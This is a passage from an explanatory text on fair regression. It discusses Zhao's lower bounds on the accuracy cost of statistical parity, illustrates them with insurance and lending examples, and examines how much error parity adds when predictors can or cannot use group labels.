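The total error over the whole population can be small even when one group's error is large. Zhao proves that, under parity, the total error is at least the Wasserstein distance multiplied by the smaller group's share. Suppose 10% of an insurer's enrollees have mental health disorders, they cost $4,000 a year more than other enrollees at every rank, and a formula could predict everyone's costs perfectly. A formula with parity then has a mean absolute error of at least $400. It reaches this minimum if it predicts the other enrollees' costs exactly and predicts $4,000 too little for everyone with a disorder. Zhao therefore recommends averaging the two groups' errors with equal weight, which gives at least $2,000 in this example.

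These bounds account only for the error that parity adds because outcomes differ between groups. Half of each group repays the lender, so the outcome distributions are identical and the bound is zero. Exact parity still adds 0.006 to the squared error, because the lender's features separate repayers from defaulters better in group B than in group A. A lender who could predict repayment perfectly would satisfy parity without increasing the error.

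These losses in accuracy are all measured against the recorded outcomes. Zhao cites Blum and Stangl (2020), who proved that if the recorded outcomes are biased against a group, a fairness constraint can help recover the most accurate classifier. Their constraint was equal opportunity, not parity, but any measured loss of accuracy could be misleading if the recorded outcomes are biased.

### The need for group membership

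The developer needs to know a person's group to find their rank within it. The predictors of Chzhen and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all use group membership when they score someone. In the California study, the income model did not use race, but the adjustment did. Zhao notes that rules often prohibit using sensitive data this way.

Exact parity can increase error much more when the score can't use the group label. Suppose the two groups are equally large, the only feature x is 0 or 1, and the outcome always equals x. Suppose also that x is 1 for half of group A and three quarters of group B. Without the label, the two groups' scores have the same distribution only if the score ignores x. The best such predictor gives everyone 0.625 and has a squared error of 0.234. With the label, the method above gives 0.5 to a quarter of each group and the correct value to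 everyone else, so its squared error is 0.0625.

Zhao argues that parity reduces accuracy more for predictors that can use the label, because they are more accurate before the constraint and have the same options under parity as predictors without it. In the example, both kinds of predictor are perfect without the constraint, but the one without the label loses almost four times as much accuracy, so the two do not have the same options under parity. Zhao's conclusion does hold when only the label carries information about the outcome, because a predictor without it then has no accuracy to lose.

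Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm needs group labels only during training, so it is an option where the law forbids using them for individual decisions. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) studies approximate parity with and without group labels.
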